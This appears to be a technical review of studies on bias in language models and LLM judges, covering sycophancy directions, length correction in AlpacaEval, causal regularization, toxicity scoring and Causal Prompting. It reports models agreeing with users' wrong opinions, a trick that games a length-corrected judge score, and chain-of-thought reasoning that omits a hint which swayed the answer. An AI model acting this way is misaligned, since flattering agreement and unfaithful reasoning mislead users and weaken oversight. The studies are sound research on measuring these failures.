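Models still tend to side with the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, told users about their posts with the models' independent judgements of the same posts. The replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an opinion introduced with "I think" sways models more than the same opinion from a third person, and that claiming expertise makes little difference. Most measures of this tendency treat zero as the best score. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot detect when a model has started to lean against the user. A signed average effect can measure bias in either direction.

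An opinion can be evidence, which makes the warranted effect hard to set. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, avoided this by using multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly without a cue, and cues that point to a wrong answer. Besides a user's suggestion, the cues include irrelevant facts or arguments, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer from the model itself. A question counts as *flipped* if the cue makes the model switch to the wrong answer and as *resisted* if the model stays with the right one. For each cue, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over each group and took the difference:

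d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

Both groups of prompts contain the cue, so d reflects what separates giving in from resisting, and not merely the cue's presence. They computed d on some datasets and tested it on another, subtracting α · d from the numbers at the last token in every layer. For each model they chose the α that corrected the most flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the resisted ones. The random column follows from the ratios they report:

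| Model | Flipped answers corrected | With a random direction | Resisted answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 4.7% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 1.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 1.1% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 0.2% | 96.4% |

The random directions measure how often an arbitrary disturbance moves a model off a wrong answer. The fitted directions corrected 4 to 31 times as many flipped answers, so what they represent contributes to the flips. It is only a partial cause, because about 80% to 93% of the flipped answers stayed wrong, depending on the model. The rest of the effect could act through other directions or through earlier words in the prompt, which the intervention did not change.

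These percentages depend on α, so they do not measure the direction's share of the effect. With a larger α, chosen for recovery alone, Llama corrected 29% of its flipped answers on average, compared with 0.8% for a random direction. It is also unclear what the directions represent. If flipped questions are harder, subtracting d could partly work by making the model more confident in its original answer.

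The method can also do harm when used as a remedy. With it, Mistral regained 13.2% of the correct answers that the cue had flipped but lost 9.6% of those that the cue had not. Its accuracy would therefore improve overall only if the cue flipped more than about 42% of the answers it would otherwise get right. For Gemma, the threshold is about 14%. These results apply only to single-letter answers. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and pointed a different way.

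Gupta and colleagues trace most of the susceptibility to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama flipped on 11 questions before that training and about 5,950 after it, and three of the other four models showed a similar increase. OLMo's developers released intermediate versions, so the change can be measured by stage. Its flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first stage, when the model learned from example conversations.

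Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave a more complete causal account of how stated opinions affect answers. They ran a question with and without the user's wrong opinion. At the last token, they then replaced the activations from the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, with those from the run without the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, although the model does not select an answer until layer 17. As a control, they changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two options, with no opinion in the prompt. Replacing activations in this case had no effect before layer 17, so the earlier layers carry the opinion rather than the answer.

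Switching off a small set of attention heads in those earlier layers removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads. Different heads were responsible when the user only asked "Are you sure?", so a fix for one kind of pressure may not work for another.

All of these tests use wrong opinions. A model that cannot use an opinion would not benefit from a correct one either, so a complete test needs both kinds. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models followed a wrong suggestion and how often a correct one helped. Removing the direction for agreement gave inconsistent results. The rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one dataset, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on school maths problems.

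### Removing the effect of length from a judge's preferences

Developers who cannot alter a judge's internal numbers can correct its verdicts afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A model's score is its win rate, and long responses won more often. The correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

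P(m beats b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δlength / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Here θ is the general strength of the model m or the baseline b, Δlength is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word matters less. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. For example, two models might be equally strong, with φ equal to 0.8. If one writes responses that are one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers them 65% of the time, and the correction brings this back to 50%.

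The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction for response length, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same correction and calls length a confounding factor. But a model determines how long its responses are, so length is a mediator. Dubois and colleagues recognize this, although they also call it a confounder. Adjusting for length removes part of the model's real effect on the judge. This is justified only if nothing of value affects the judge through length, but a response may be longer because it includes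 a step that the others left out.

The regression does not distinguish such a step from padding. If a model's longer responses are also its better ones, φ captures the difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues show how someone could exploit this by cutting a model's responses to a few characters, except where they compare well with the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large values of φ lowered the inflated score only to 12.2%.

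Using a single coefficient per model also assumes that length always has an effect in the same direction. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared the reasoning of two models that had both answered correctly. The new model won 82.7% of these comparisons when its reasoning was much shorter and 20.0% when it was much longer, probably because the extra text rambled.

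A correction can keep the useful part of length by removing only the judge's excess preference for it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated ratings of how appropriate a learner's requests are, where longer requests tend to be better because they include reasons and softening phrases. It regresses the difference between the judge's score and the average human score on length. The judge added 0.23 points per standard deviation of length beyond what people gave (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). This estimate is close to the effect of length on the prediction minus its effect on the label, although it rests on a correlation and not on edited texts. The method also accepts people's preference for length as the target. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected for a similar reason, since the people in their data also preferred longer responses.

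## Training a model to match an estimated effect

Correcting a judge's verdicts afterwards leaves the judge as biased as before. A developer who can retrain the model can instead train it until each feature's effect on the prediction equals its effect on the label. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) first estimate how much each attribute affects the label, then penalise the model whenever its predictions on a counterfactual pair differ by an amount other than that estimate. Using a numerical estimate avoids the all-or-nothing choice in some earlier methods, which classified attributes as spurious or genuine and trained the model to ignore the spurious ones, so that one misclassification could make it ignore an attribute it needed.

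### The penalty on counterfactual pairs

Let f(x) be the predicted probability that text x is favourable, x′ the same text with attribute a changed, L the label and TEₐ the estimated effect of a on the label. Training minimises

loss = E[error(f(x), L)] + R · Σₐ E[(f(x) − f(x′) − TEₐ)²]

The first term is the usual prediction error, and R sets the strength of the penalty.

In the 100 invented film reviews, the director's name has no effect on the verdict, so the correct target is zero. If a favourable review scores 0.85 with the name and 0.80 without it, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 after multiplying by R = 100. Training can remove this penalty only by closing the gap between the two scores. If stage one instead used the correlation as its estimate of the effect, the target would be 0.60, because 80% of the reviews with the name are favourable, compared with 20% of the others. The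 penalty would then be (0.05 − 0.60)² = 0.3025 before multiplying by R, and training would reduce it by pushing the gap towards 0.60, twelve times its original size.

The target is an average, but the penalty applies to each pair. If D is the change in prediction for a pair, then

E[(D − TE)²] = (E[D] − TE)² + Var(D)

so variation between texts adds to the penalty even when the average is exactly right. For an irrelevant feature this is an advantage, because effects that cancel in an average still count. For a necessary feature it can do harm. In the 100 pizza sentences, negation reverses every verdict, but its average effect is −0.24. A classifier that reads every sentence correctly incurs a penalty of 0.94, while one that ignores negation incurs only 0.06.

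### When the data determine the effect on the label

Kumar and colleagues prove that the effect is identified if the label depends only on the text, as when annotators read a review and judge it. The causal graph is then A → X → L, where A is the attribute and X the text, and

P(L = ℓ | do(A = a)) = Σₓ P(L = ℓ | x) · P(x | do(A = a))

Setting the attribute changes which texts occur, but not how annotators judge a given text. We can therefore use rewritten texts to estimate which texts occur when the attribute is set, and labelled texts to estimate how annotators judge them. A hidden common cause of the attribute and the rest of the text does not bias the estimated effect, because it can affect the label only through the text.

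The formula also needs P(L | x) for the rewritten texts. Annotators could label these texts to provide it. Using a model trained on the original labels is cheaper, but if that model has learned to rely on the director's name, its predictions for the rewritten texts will include the bias that the estimate is supposed to reveal.

The effect is also identified if attributes influence the label directly, as long as the data record all the attributes that do. Back-door adjustment for the other attributes then works as usual. It fails in this graph:

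A ← U → L, with A → X

Here U is an unrecorded cause of both the attribute and the label. Suppose the labels are the reviewers' star ratings, and a director's fame leads reviewers to mention the name and to give an extra star that nothing in the text explains. Adjusting for the text does not block the path through U, so the same data could arise whether or not the name affects the rating. Kumar and colleagues also give no guarantee for graphs in which the label causes the text.

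### Estimates on three datasets

**Syn-Text** consists of artificial sentences. Words for fruit or flowers influence the label, with a true effect of 0.29. Words for film genres have no effect on the label but correlate with another cause of it, which the harder version of the dataset leaves out. **MNIST34** contains images of handwritten 3s and 4s. The label depends on digit and colour, and rotation is spurious. **Twitter-AAE** contains tweets labelled as positive or negative, and the spurious attribute is the author's race, inferred from dialect. GPT-3.5 rewrote each tweet in the other dialect but sometimes made unrelated changes, such as adding a hashtag.

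The researchers varied how often the spurious attribute agreed with the label. In Syn-Text, they instead varied how often it agreed with the label's other cause. Agreement of 50% means no correlation. The table shows the spurious attribute's effect as estimated by RieszNet, a neural estimator. The true effect is zero in the first three rows and presumably in the fourth.

| Dataset | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
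|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Text, other cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Syn-Text, other cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MNIST34 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Twitter-AAE | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates are worst where the correlation is strongest, which is also where a model most needs correcting. A hidden common cause explains the second row but not the fourth, since the sentiment labels depend only on the tweets. Identification guarantees a correct answer only with unlimited data, and at 99% correlation very few tweets break the pattern. Unlike the formula above, the estimator also adjusts for the whole text, so overlap fails.

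RieszNet can be unstable as well. *CausalSent* (2025), which applies it to film reviews, reports effect estimates outside the possible range of −1 to 1 when training also updated the underlying language model.

The label in MNIST34 follows the same rule as Fawkes and Evans's two coins, with digit and colour in place of the coins. So if the two digits are equally common, colour has an average effect of zero, and stage one would class it as spurious, along with rotation. The published estimates cover only rotation.

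### Why the ranking can be enough

Kumar and colleagues prove that in a simple linear case the estimates only have to be in the right order. The classifier adds up a causal part, with weights w_c, and a spurious part, with weights w_s, and the total length of the weights is fixed:

‖w_c‖² + ‖w_s‖² = 1

The proof replaces the squared difference with a penalty on the weights:

R · (‖w_c‖ / |TE_c| + ‖w_s‖ / |TE_s|)

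The smaller an attribute's estimated effect, the larger the penalty for using it. Suppose the estimates are 0.30 for the causal attribute and 0.15 for the spurious one, whose true effect is zero. Before multiplying by R, the penalty is 1/0.30 = 3.33 for a classifier that uses only the causal attribute, and 0.8/0.30 + 0.6/0.15 = 6.67 for one whose causal and spurious weights have lengths 0.8 and 0.6. The two lengths always sum to at least 1, so any use of the spurious attribute carries a larger penalty than using the causal one alone, and with a large enough R the difference outweighs any improvement in fit. Doubling both estimates halves every penalty and changes nothing else. But if the stage-one estimate for the spurious attribute is 0.70, the penalty for using it alone is only 1.43, and a large R leads to the wrong classifier.

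The proof assumes that the text's internal representation is fixed and stores each attribute in separate numbers. With several attributes, the result is weaker and requires the estimates for causal attributes to exceed those for spurious ones by a certain factor. Training with the penalty then favors the desired classifier over the one that ordinary training would choose, but not necessarily over every other classifier. The theorem also doesn't cover the squared-difference penalty, which trains the model to match an estimate of 0.15 regardless of how well the estimates rank the attributes.

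Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested the weight penalty on synthetic data. It succeeded where three penalties that ignore causal effects failed, which was when the shortcut correlated with features the model needed or with the label itself. However, they had set the effects by hand to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, and these values already identify the shortcut. In a small neural network, the penalties worked less well even in the easiest case. On MNLI, with negation as the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce its weight also made the predictions worse, which is unsurprising if the model needs negation for the task.

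### What the training achieved

Kumar and colleagues used the squared-difference penalty in their experiments with small networks and BERT. They measured accuracy as the average over two groups, examples that fit the spurious correlation and examples that break it. They measured reliance on the spurious attribute as the change in predicted probability when only that attribute changes.

On Syn-Text with the hidden cause, the method had the highest accuracy and the lowest reliance at every level of correlation. On MNIST34, its accuracy was similar to that of most alternatives, but its reliance was much lower. On the tweets, it again had the lowest reliance, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Adding counterfactual copies to the training data gave higher accuracy on the tweets, but the resulting model relied on race more than one trained the ordinary way. The reliance results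 are weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because the penalty trains the model on the same kind of pairs that the reliance test uses.

These results are surprisingly good given the estimates. At 99% correlation on the tweets, the stage-one estimate of the effect was as high as 0.40, so the penalty should have trained the model to treat the two dialects differently. In a further test on Syn-Text, the researchers set the target to 1, and the model's reliance on the spurious attribute still stayed near zero. The ranking theorem, which they suggest may explain this robustness, cannot explain it here because at high correlations the estimate for the spurious attribute (0.70) exceeds the estimate for the causal one (0.29).

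The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation. It subtracts the same TE whether the original text has the attribute or lacks it, although the difference f(x) − f(x′) changes sign between the two cases. If both groups are equally large, the average penalty is

½(D − TE)² + ½(−D − TE)² = D² + TE²

which is smallest at D = 0 for any TE. If the experiments used the formula in this form, the method taught the model to ignore the attribute regardless of the estimate. That would protect against errors for spurious attributes, but it would also suppress attributes that the model needs.

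### A target other than zero

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, match effects that are mostly not zero. They train Llama-3.1-8B to predict how people in 14 countries answer survey questions, given a description such as "rural, married, college-educated man". For each pair of descriptions that differ in one attribute, they compare the shift in the model's answers with the shift in the survey. If ΔF(k) is the change in the share of answers at or below option k, the penalty is

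(1/K) Σₖ |ΔF_model(k) − ΔF_survey(k)|

Matching the shifts raised the agreement between model and survey from 81.25 to 82.68 out of 100 for descriptions with one attribute. The gain is small because matching a shift does not determine the level of the predictions. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 is the same shift as moving from 0.10 to 0.15. Adding a loss that trains the model on each group's most common answer raised agreement to 85.87, although using that loss alone lowered agreement from 81.25 to 80.30. SimLLM, an existing method that fine-tunes on survey data without matching effects, reached 84.49.

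Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the survey does not show how marriage affects a person's opinions. But the difference between groups is the right target for predicting a group's answers, whether or not it is causal. Noise is a bigger concern, because they keep comparisons with as few as ten respondents in each group, where the standard error of a difference in shares can reach 0.22.

### Scoring words by replacing them

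*Controlled generation* steers a language model's output towards or away from an attribute such as toxicity, often with the help of a classifier. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in abusive posts, so classifiers learn to treat them as toxic, and a model steered by such a classifier stops mentioning these groups. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, instead score a word w by how much the toxicity score f falls when another word replaces it:

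ATE(w) = average over sentences s containing w of [f(s) − average over w′ of f(s′)]

Here s′ is the sentence with w′ in place of w. RoBERTa, a small language model, generates replacements that fit the context. The estimate uses only sentences that contain w, so in the terms used here it is an ATT. A sentence's overall score is the highest ATE among its words.

For their theoretical analysis, Madhavan and Wadhawan use a crude classifier that scores each word by the share of sentences containing it that are toxic, and each sentence by its highest-scoring word. Suppose "idiots" scores 0.9, "female" 0.5 and all other words 0.1. Replacing "female" with "young" in "those female idiots" leaves the score at 0.9, so the effect is zero. In "a female doctor", the same replacement lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1. If the sentences containing "female" are split evenly between these two kinds, the word's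 ATE is 0.2, below its score of 0.5. Replacing "idiots" in "those idiots" lowers the score by 0.8.

Under two assumptions, a word that merely accompanies toxic words has an ATE of at most 0.25. The first is that each toxic sentence containing the word also contains another word with a higher score. The second is that the replacement is less toxic than the rest of the sentence. Replacing the harmless word then has no effect in toxic sentences. Let p be the share of the word's sentences that are toxic. In the remaining share, 1 − p, replacing the word can lower the score by at most p, so the average effect is at most p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25.

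The theorem sets no minimum ATE for toxic words, so 0.25 does not separate them from non-toxic words. For example, replacing "stupid" in "stupid idiots" leaves the score at 0.9. An insulting word that usually appears beside a worse insult therefore gets a low ATE.

The experiments used seven classifiers and two collections of online posts. These are some of the results for one collection, with the classifier's own toxicity score next to the ATE:

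| Classifier | "gay", score | "gay", ATE | "black", score | "black", ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.470 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.653 | 0.204 | 0.335 | 0.071 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.657 | 0.107 | 0.510 | 0.047 |
| Neural network, one layer | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 | 0.059 |

The ATE is lower in most cases, which Madhavan and Wadhawan take as a reduction in bias. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the ATE is a difference between scores and the other column is a score. On the other collection, gradient boosting gave "African", "black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic" the same score, 0.269. This is presumably its default for words that don't affect its prediction, and subtracting one such score from another gives about zero whether or not the classifier is biased. The tables also contain no toxic words, so they do not show that the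 method separates toxic words from harmless ones.

The ATE here is an effect on the classifier's prediction, not on the label. If a classifier has learned to react to "gay", replacing the word measures that reaction but does not correct it. Madhavan and Wadhawan acknowledge that the scores depend on the underlying classifier.

Their 2024 experiments generate no text. In *CFL*, Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) used such scores to steer language models and reported less toxic output with little loss of fluency. They also reported less unintended bias on BOLD, a test of how models write about different groups.

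### Rewriting data until a feature is uninformative

Sun and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the training data, so that a bias feature B gives no information about the label. Information gain measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about L:

IG(L, B) = H(L) − H(L | B)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. In the film reviews, half the verdicts are favourable, so H(L) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a review names the director makes one verdict 80% likely and reduces the entropy to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. Removing the name from 15 favourable reviews and inserting it into 15 unfavourable ones leaves 25 reviews for each combination of verdict and name (present or absent), so the gain is zero.

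The procedure for instruction-tuning data (questions with model answers) has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the original data.
2. Use an automatic method to find features that this model relies on.
3. Calculate the smallest number of rewrites that would make the labels equally common for each value of the feature.
4. Have a language model rewrite those examples, check that the feature has changed, and retry up to three times.
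5. Fine-tune the original model on the new data.

For question answering, the feature was the fame of the person or place in the answer. For sentiment it was negation, and for inference and paraphrase detection it was word overlap. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the data, and the researchers then trained both Llama and Gemma 2 9B on the result. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Test | Llama, original data | Llama, rewritten | Gemma, original data | Gemma, rewritten |
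|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference, used in training) | 84.3 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| SNLI (inference) | 71.2 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| QQP (paraphrase, used in training) | 86.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 62.2 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (question answering) | 86.6 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.3 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
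| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.7 | 52.8 | 24.1 | 27.3 |

The small losses on MNLI and QQP are expected, because a shortcut helps on data from the same source. Balancing word overlap brought gains of 2 to 4 points on new inference and paraphrase data, while balancing negation and fame brought at most 0.4. The largest gain, on TruthfulQA, has no obvious connection to any of these features. Rewriting also makes training data more varied, so the experiment needed a control with the same number of rewrites that kept the original correlations.

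### Prior knowledge and the cost of errors

Kumar and colleagues' method requires a list of attributes, their values in every training text, and counterfactual versions of the texts, but the developer does not need to know which attributes are spurious. Causal ATE needs no list, because it can score every word, but it needs a toxicity classifier. Sun and colleagues' method finds the features itself, but only for tasks with a standard answer, which excludes essays and open conversation. Sun and colleagues assume that these features have no effect on the label, and do not estimate it.

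Errors in the estimate also affect the two methods differently. With the squared-difference penalty applied as intended, an estimate that is 0.3 too high pushes the model towards a bias of 0.3, more strongly as R increases. In Causal ATE, a sentence takes the score of its worst word, so overestimating a harmless word's score is enough to discourage every sentence that contains it. An underestimate matters only if no other word in the sentence scores high.

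Data rewriting can produce mislabelled training examples, because the check in step 4 confirms that the feature changed but not that the old label still fits. Changing the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, for example, can easily break the entailment between them. The method also balances only the most prominent feature in each task, so other features can remain as informative as before.

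## Front-door adjustment through the chain of thought

Most users of commercial models cannot retrain them, so some researchers try to remove bias while the model is answering. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with front-door adjustment, Pearl's method for handling unmeasured confounders. It treats the chain of thought as a mediator between the prompt and the answer, samples many chains, and combines their answers using weights meant to cancel the confounding.

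### The front-door formula

Back-door adjustment needs data on the confounders. Front-door adjustment needs data on a mediator instead. Let X be the treatment, R the mediator, Y the outcome and U a confounder that nobody recorded:

X → R → Y, with X ← U → Y

In Pearl's standard example, X is smoking, R is tar in the lungs, Y is cancer, and U is a gene that makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. The method has three conditions:

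1. Every directed path from X to Y passes through R.
2. No back-door path from X to R is open.
3. X blocks every back-door path from R to Y.

Under the first condition, changing X can affect Y only by changing R, so

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | do(x)) · P(y | do(r))

The second condition makes P(r | do(x)) equal to P(r | x). The path X ← U → Y ← R does not interfere, because Y is a collider on it. The third condition allows back-door adjustment for X when estimating the effect of R:

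P(y | do(r)) = Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) · P(x′)

Substituting both results gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) · P(x′)

The inner sum covers all treatment values, not just x, so each mediator value must occur with every treatment value. This is another overlap condition.

In an invented population, half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Among smokers, 70% of those with tar and 50% of those without it fall ill. Among non-smokers, the figures are 40% and 20%. In total, 68% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers fall ill, a difference of 46 percentage points. Averaged across the two groups, tar raises the risk from 35% to 55%. If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 35% = 53%, and if nobody did, 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 35% = 37%. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 16 points, and the other 30 points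 of the difference come from the confounder.

### How Causal Prompting works

In Causal Prompting, X is the prompt, R the chain of thought and Y the answer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Add a few solved examples, called demonstrations, to the question and sample m chains of thought.
2. Convert each chain into a list of numbers with a small language model, group similar chains into K clusters, and take the chain nearest the centre of each cluster as its representative.
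3. Weight each cluster by its share of the m chains, as an estimate of P(r | x).
4. For each representative, find the training questions on which the model's wrong reasoning looked most similar, and put them in a new prompt with both the wrong and the corrected reasoning.
5. Give the model this prompt, the original question and the representative chain, tell it to improve the reasoning, and sample T answers.
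6. Choose the answer y with the largest weight:

weight(y) = Σ_k (size of cluster k / m) · (share of cluster k's T answers that equal y)

Suppose that 10 chains form clusters of 6 and 4, and the model gives five answers for each cluster. If A is 2 of the 5 answers for the larger cluster and all 5 for the smaller one, its weight is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. If the other three answers are all B, B's weight is 0.36. The usual alternative, *self-consistency*, takes a majority vote over the answers at the end of the original chains. If the six chains in the larger cluster ended in B and the other four in A, self-consistency would choose B.

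Steps 4 and 5 approximate the inner sum. Averaging over all possible prompts is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues start from an approximation that replaces the average output with the output for an average input. Prompts can't be averaged either, so they use the most similar demonstrations instead. They don't change the test question, because that would change its meaning. A few similar examples poorly approximate an average over all prompts, but they may well help a model correct its reasoning, which is also the purpose the researchers give for using them.

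### Accuracy and ablations

The main experiments used 40 chains, eight clusters and ten answers per cluster. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 82.41% with self-consistency to 87.95%. GSM8K has no version designed to expose a bias, so this gain could come from better reasoning in general. Three other tasks have an original test set and an adversarial one:

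| Task | Original, self-consistency | Original, Causal Prompting | Adversarial, self-consistency | Adversarial, Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards one aspect of a product | 80.56 | 79.78 | 73.53 | 78.69 |
| Natural language inference | 76.17 | 76.67 | 57.16 | 58.62 |
| Fact verification | 93.40 | 95.40 | 79.10 | 82.30 |

The sentiment result looks most like debiasing, since accuracy rose by 5 points on the adversarial set and fell slightly on the original one. Some adversarial reviews add an opinion about a different aspect, which the model should ignore. Others reverse the opinion about the target aspect, which changes the correct answer, so the score does not isolate the influence of irrelevant text. The gain on adversarial inference is 11 of 754 examples and could be due to chance.

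The published scores also benefit from a tuned threshold. The method runs only when the majority answer's share of the first vote is below the threshold, and the researchers report results for the threshold that worked best for each model and dataset. Applying the method to every example lowered accuracy considerably on the three tasks in the table. The researchers explain that the wrong and corrected reasoning in a demonstration usually end in opposite labels, which can lead the model to change a correct answer. If the method removed confounding, it should not need to be switched off when the model is confident.

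The ablations help to show where the gains come from. They cover GSM8K, algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset, and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.41 | 56.61 | 52.70 | 41.37 |
| Causal Prompting | 87.95 | 62.76 | 58.50 | 48.07 |
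| Random demonstrations | 86.13 | 52.99 | 56.90 | 47.38 |
| Eight random chains, equal weights | 84.46 | 56.70 | 56.40 | 47.12 |
| Eight clusters, equal weights | 81.35 | 45.07 | 55.10 | 41.29 |
| One cluster | 83.40 | 44.14 | 55.60 | 32.19 |

The version with random chains has no clusters or causal weights. It revises eight drafts using corrected examples and takes a vote. That alone achieves 86% of the full gain on MuSiQue, 64% on HotpotQA and 37% on GSM8K, but almost none on MATH. Retrieving similar demonstrations instead of random ones matters mainly on MATH.

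Weighting all clusters equally hurts performance because a rare line of reasoning then counts as much as a common one. Zhang and colleagues take this result as support for the front-door estimate. But the weights measure how common each line of reasoning is, and self-consistency already uses that information.

Extra sampling is a less likely explanation. The baseline uses 40 chains and the full method adds 80 revised answers, but Zhang and colleagues also compared the two with equal compute. Self-consistency's performance levelled off as the number of votes grew to 100, and Causal Prompting still performed better. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that revises the drafts without seeing corrected examples, which would separate the benefit of the examples from that of a second attempt.

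Differences of a few points in these ablations should also be interpreted cautiously. Sampling only eight chains and forming eight clusters should be nearly equivalent to picking eight random chains with equal weights. Yet that version scored 82.11% on GSM8K and 42.40% on MuSiQue, which is 2.4 and 4.7 points lower. Either the set-ups differed in some undescribed way or the results are quite noisy.

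The appendix works through a question about a merchant who can buy $5,000 of jewelry, expected to gain 2.5%, or $8,000 of electronics, expected to gain 1.2%. The larger profit is $125, from the jewelry. Self-consistency chose $96, by 19 votes to 18, while Causal Prompting gave $125 a weight of 0.755. Clustering, rather than the revision step, caused this reversal. At least 12 of the 19 chains that ended in $96 were in clusters whose representative ended in $125, so representatives with the right answer stood for 82.5% of the chains before any revision. None of the 20 revisions of the two wrong representatives reached $125. The result was lucky, and it shows that a cluster's share of the chains can be a poor estimate of how often the model reaches a given conclusion.

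In a second example, about the Walton family, the correct answer "Sam Walton" won with a weight of 0.32, ahead of "John Walton" with 0.29 and "John" with 0.19. The last two answers refer to the same person, so counting them together would have made the wrong answer win.

### Whether anything confounds the prompt

The method can remove confounding only if there is an arrow from U to the prompt. As shown earlier, no such arrow exists when the user alone chooses the prompt. The accuracy gains do not depend on the causal argument being right.

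Zhang and colleagues describe U as biases from the training corpus. These are stored in the model's fixed weights, so they do not vary and cannot be a confounder. They also describe U as a hidden concept or an implicit conclusion that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. This can vary, but the model computes it from the prompt, so the arrow runs from X to U and U is a mediator.

Without a confounder, sampling answers to the prompt is enough to estimate P(y | do(x)), and self-consistency already does this. When Causal Prompting gives a different answer from self-consistency, the difference must come from the new prompt, the clustering or chance.

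Estimating the prompt's causal effect, P(y | do(x)), also doesn't remove bias that is itself causal. If a name on a CV causes a model to give a lower score, even a perfect estimate would include that effect and reproduce the bias. To remove it, a developer has to block the particular path through which the name affects the score.

### Whether the reasoning carries the whole effect

The first front-door condition requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. But a model computes its answer from both the prompt and the reasoning, so the prompt can also affect the answer directly. The size of this direct effect has to be measured.

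One type of evidence comes from hints that models do not mention. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) added hints for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include trials in which the hint had no effect, so there was little reason to mention it, and the study detected mentions by matching keywords such as "notice" and "verified". When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, models answered yes 99.4% of the time, but the question is leading.

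A hint can also act through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a model might start to favour option B because a professor recommended it, write an argument for B, and then rely on that argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested this with three small models, in cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it. The paper used causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that passes through a mediator, here the reasoning, from the rest. It found that the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence.

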